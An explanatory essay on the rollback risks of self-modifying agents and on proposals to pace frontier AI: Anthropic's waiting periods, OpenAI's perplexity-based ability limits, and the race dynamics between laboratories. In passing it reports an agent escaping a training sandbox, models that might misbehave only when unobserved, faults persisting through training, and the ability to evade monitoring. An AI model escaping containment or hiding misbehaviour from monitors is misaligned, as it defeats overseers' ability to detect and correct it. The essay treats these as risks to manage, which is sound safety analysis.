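Releasing one part of a system in stages does little good if that part's output goes to everyone at once. This could easily happen with a self-modifying system. A team might give a new version of an agent to 1% of users while that version writes skills into a library that every copy of the agent reads.

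Cloudflare first responded by planning stricter checks on the files it generates for itself and more switches for turning features off quickly. Before that work was finished, another configuration change sent to the whole network at once caused a second outage on 5 December 2025. The company then said it would require controlled releases for configuration changes, as it already did for its main software.

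Both companies had staged their large releases and exempted the small files. A small-step rule could encourage the same mistake, because a ten-line increment looks too small to need a trial.

### What rollback leaves behind

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed before they could download the corrected version. People had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's Falcon software were back online.

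Rollback restores whatever the team has saved copies of, usually code and settings. A self-modifying agent can leave much else behind:

| What the bad version left | What restoring the old code does | What else the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data sent to outsiders | Stops further leaks | Limit the damage, for example by changing passwords |
| Payments, messages or deleted files | Stops further actions | Reverse each action, if possible |
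| Memories and skills it wrote | Nothing, unless they were saved with the code | Find and remove them |
| Later increments that rely on it | May break them | Retest or remove them |
| Models trained on its output | Nothing | Return to earlier weights and train again |

The last three rows matter most for a system that builds on its own output because, unlike an ordinary program with a bug, a faulty version can help write its successor. Suppose such a system accepts 20 increments a day and a fault takes 30 days to show. By then it has accepted 600 more increments, and the team has to work out which of them used the faulty version's output. The team could return to the version before the fault and lose all 600, or remove the affected increments and test what remains.

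Removing a single old increment is also risky. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* points out that a change to an agent's shared context or scheduling can alter the inputs to unchanged parts. Later increments may depend on those altered inputs, so removing the old change can break code that nobody has edited.

Earlier experiments show that faults can outlast their source. The hyperagents trained on a contaminated benchmark kept their instruction to skip website checks even after later rounds on a clean one. In subliminal learning, a student model picked up its teacher's trait from harmless-looking data, so deleting a misaligned teacher would not repair its students.

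Rollback is more useful if a team labels every memory, skill, data set and model with the version that produced it, because the team can then find everything derived from a faulty version. Text is easy to remove, but nobody can reliably subtract the effect of one bad batch of training data from a model's weights, so the team needs to keep earlier copies of them.

Delaying what a new version can pass on is safer still. During its trial, the version could serve users but not write to shared memory, edit the system or produce training data. Anthropic has adopted a rule roughly like this for whole models.

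### Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he described what Anthropic was already doing and proposed a federal law that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

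Under the speed limit, a new frontier model with significantly greater abilities could not be used to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this waiting period. Anthropic itself adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to research aimed at making future models more capable.

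Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

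Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, along with the delay, Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

The 14-day rule forbids only capabilities research, so staff could use the new model for other work in the meantime and watch for faults. How many they find depends on how quickly faults appear. Suppose faults take 30 days on average to show and are equally likely to show on any day. The share that shows within $t$ days is

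$$1 - e^{-t/30}$$

| Length of wait | Share of faults that show |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% |
| 60 days | 86% |
| 90 days | 95% |

The 30-day average is invented, and nobody knows the real one for frontier models. OpenAI's reversed reward ruined a model in one night. The XZ backdoor was discovered within five weeks of its first release, and CrowdStrike's missing input took almost five months to come to light. A 14-day wait would have been long enough to reveal only the OpenAI error. The formula also assumes that people use the model heavily and check what it does. If a model misbehaves only in situations that don't arise during the wait, or only when it predicts that nobody will notice, people may learn no more in 90 days than in 14.

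### How much the waits would slow AI development

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, and developing its successor would take 60 days if researchers could use the new model throughout. If they had to use the previous model for the first 14 days, development would take about 62 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would extend development from 60 days to 67. The wait therefore delays progress most when each model speeds up research a great deal, which is also when a runaway process is most likely.

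Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
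|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | not given |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, but suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still have been worthwhile for the security work done during it, which these estimates don't measure.

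All these figures depend on one uncertain model, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates adds little confidence. Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A laboratory that improved its model slightly each week might never trigger the wait, even if the improvements added up to a large one. To prevent this, the law could require each model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

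Applying the wait to every improvement has a different weakness. It delays each step without limiting how large the steps are or how many a laboratory takes. If a laboratory produced a slightly better model every day, its researchers would always be using a 14-day-old model, but they would still get a better one every day. Limiting the size or number of steps requires another measure, such as a cap on the total computing power for AI research, which Lifland favours, or a limit on ability itself.

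### OpenAI's limits on ability, and the trouble with perplexity

OpenAI proposed limits of the second kind on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

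This proposal applies a small-step rule to whole models. Each limit caps the size of a step, and the evidence about safeguards determines whether the next step can go ahead. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure of ability. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures the week before and argued that laboratories should share the measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for setting the pace but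 thought it much better than computing power alone. Laboratories keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a cap on computing power misses much of the progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

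A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives examples from the reply, with scores on an index of overall ability called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
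| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A gate that measured only loss would have recorded no change between GPT-4o and o1, although ability rose by 15.5 points. It would also have rated GPT-4.5 a far bigger step from GPT-4o than o3 was, although GPT-4.5's gain in ability was less than half of o3's. This is the problem with premise 1 again, because the same step is small by one measure and large by another.

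Kaplan also objects that laboratories could respond to a limit by changing how they arrange the training or format the test text, which would shift the number. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not constrain them, and Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous.

These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI didn't quite propose that. Kaplan himself says Pachocki's common limits would rest on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, covering overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring seems especially important, since OpenAI's first limit depends on people being able to monitor the models.

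### Competition between laboratories

The main argument against one company pausing alone is that its rivals may not pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could use up about half of a three-month lead. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

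In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI makes a similar case for shared rules. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

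Some critics think the competition argument is used to excuse doing too little. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, six 14-day waits would delay that loss by at most 84 days, and argues that a company on course for catastrophe should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices, on the grounds that a company that races to set an example also pushes others to race.

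Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks a pause is the best course, because making superintelligent AI safe is likely to take many years, longer than any American lead over China. Lifland would use the pause to seek an international agreement and resume development, as slowly as possible, only if China were determined to race regardless. They disagree largely about how long safety research needs. Waits backed by US law might provide a useful part of that time if a year or two is enough, but waits of 14 or even 90 days are far too short if the research takes a decade.

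Lifland nevertheless sees some value in the 14-day experiment as practice. It requires a company to separate capabilities research from its other work, decide which models the rule covers, and keep staff from using the newest one. Copying the rule would delay another company by days, and a longer wait would need much the same procedures.

Rivals would also need to know that the company was keeping its commitment. Amodei's proposed law would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. An evaluator could check a waiting period by looking at records of which model each research job had used. A shared limit on perplexity would be harder to check, because each laboratory measures loss with its own code and their figures can't be compared directly.
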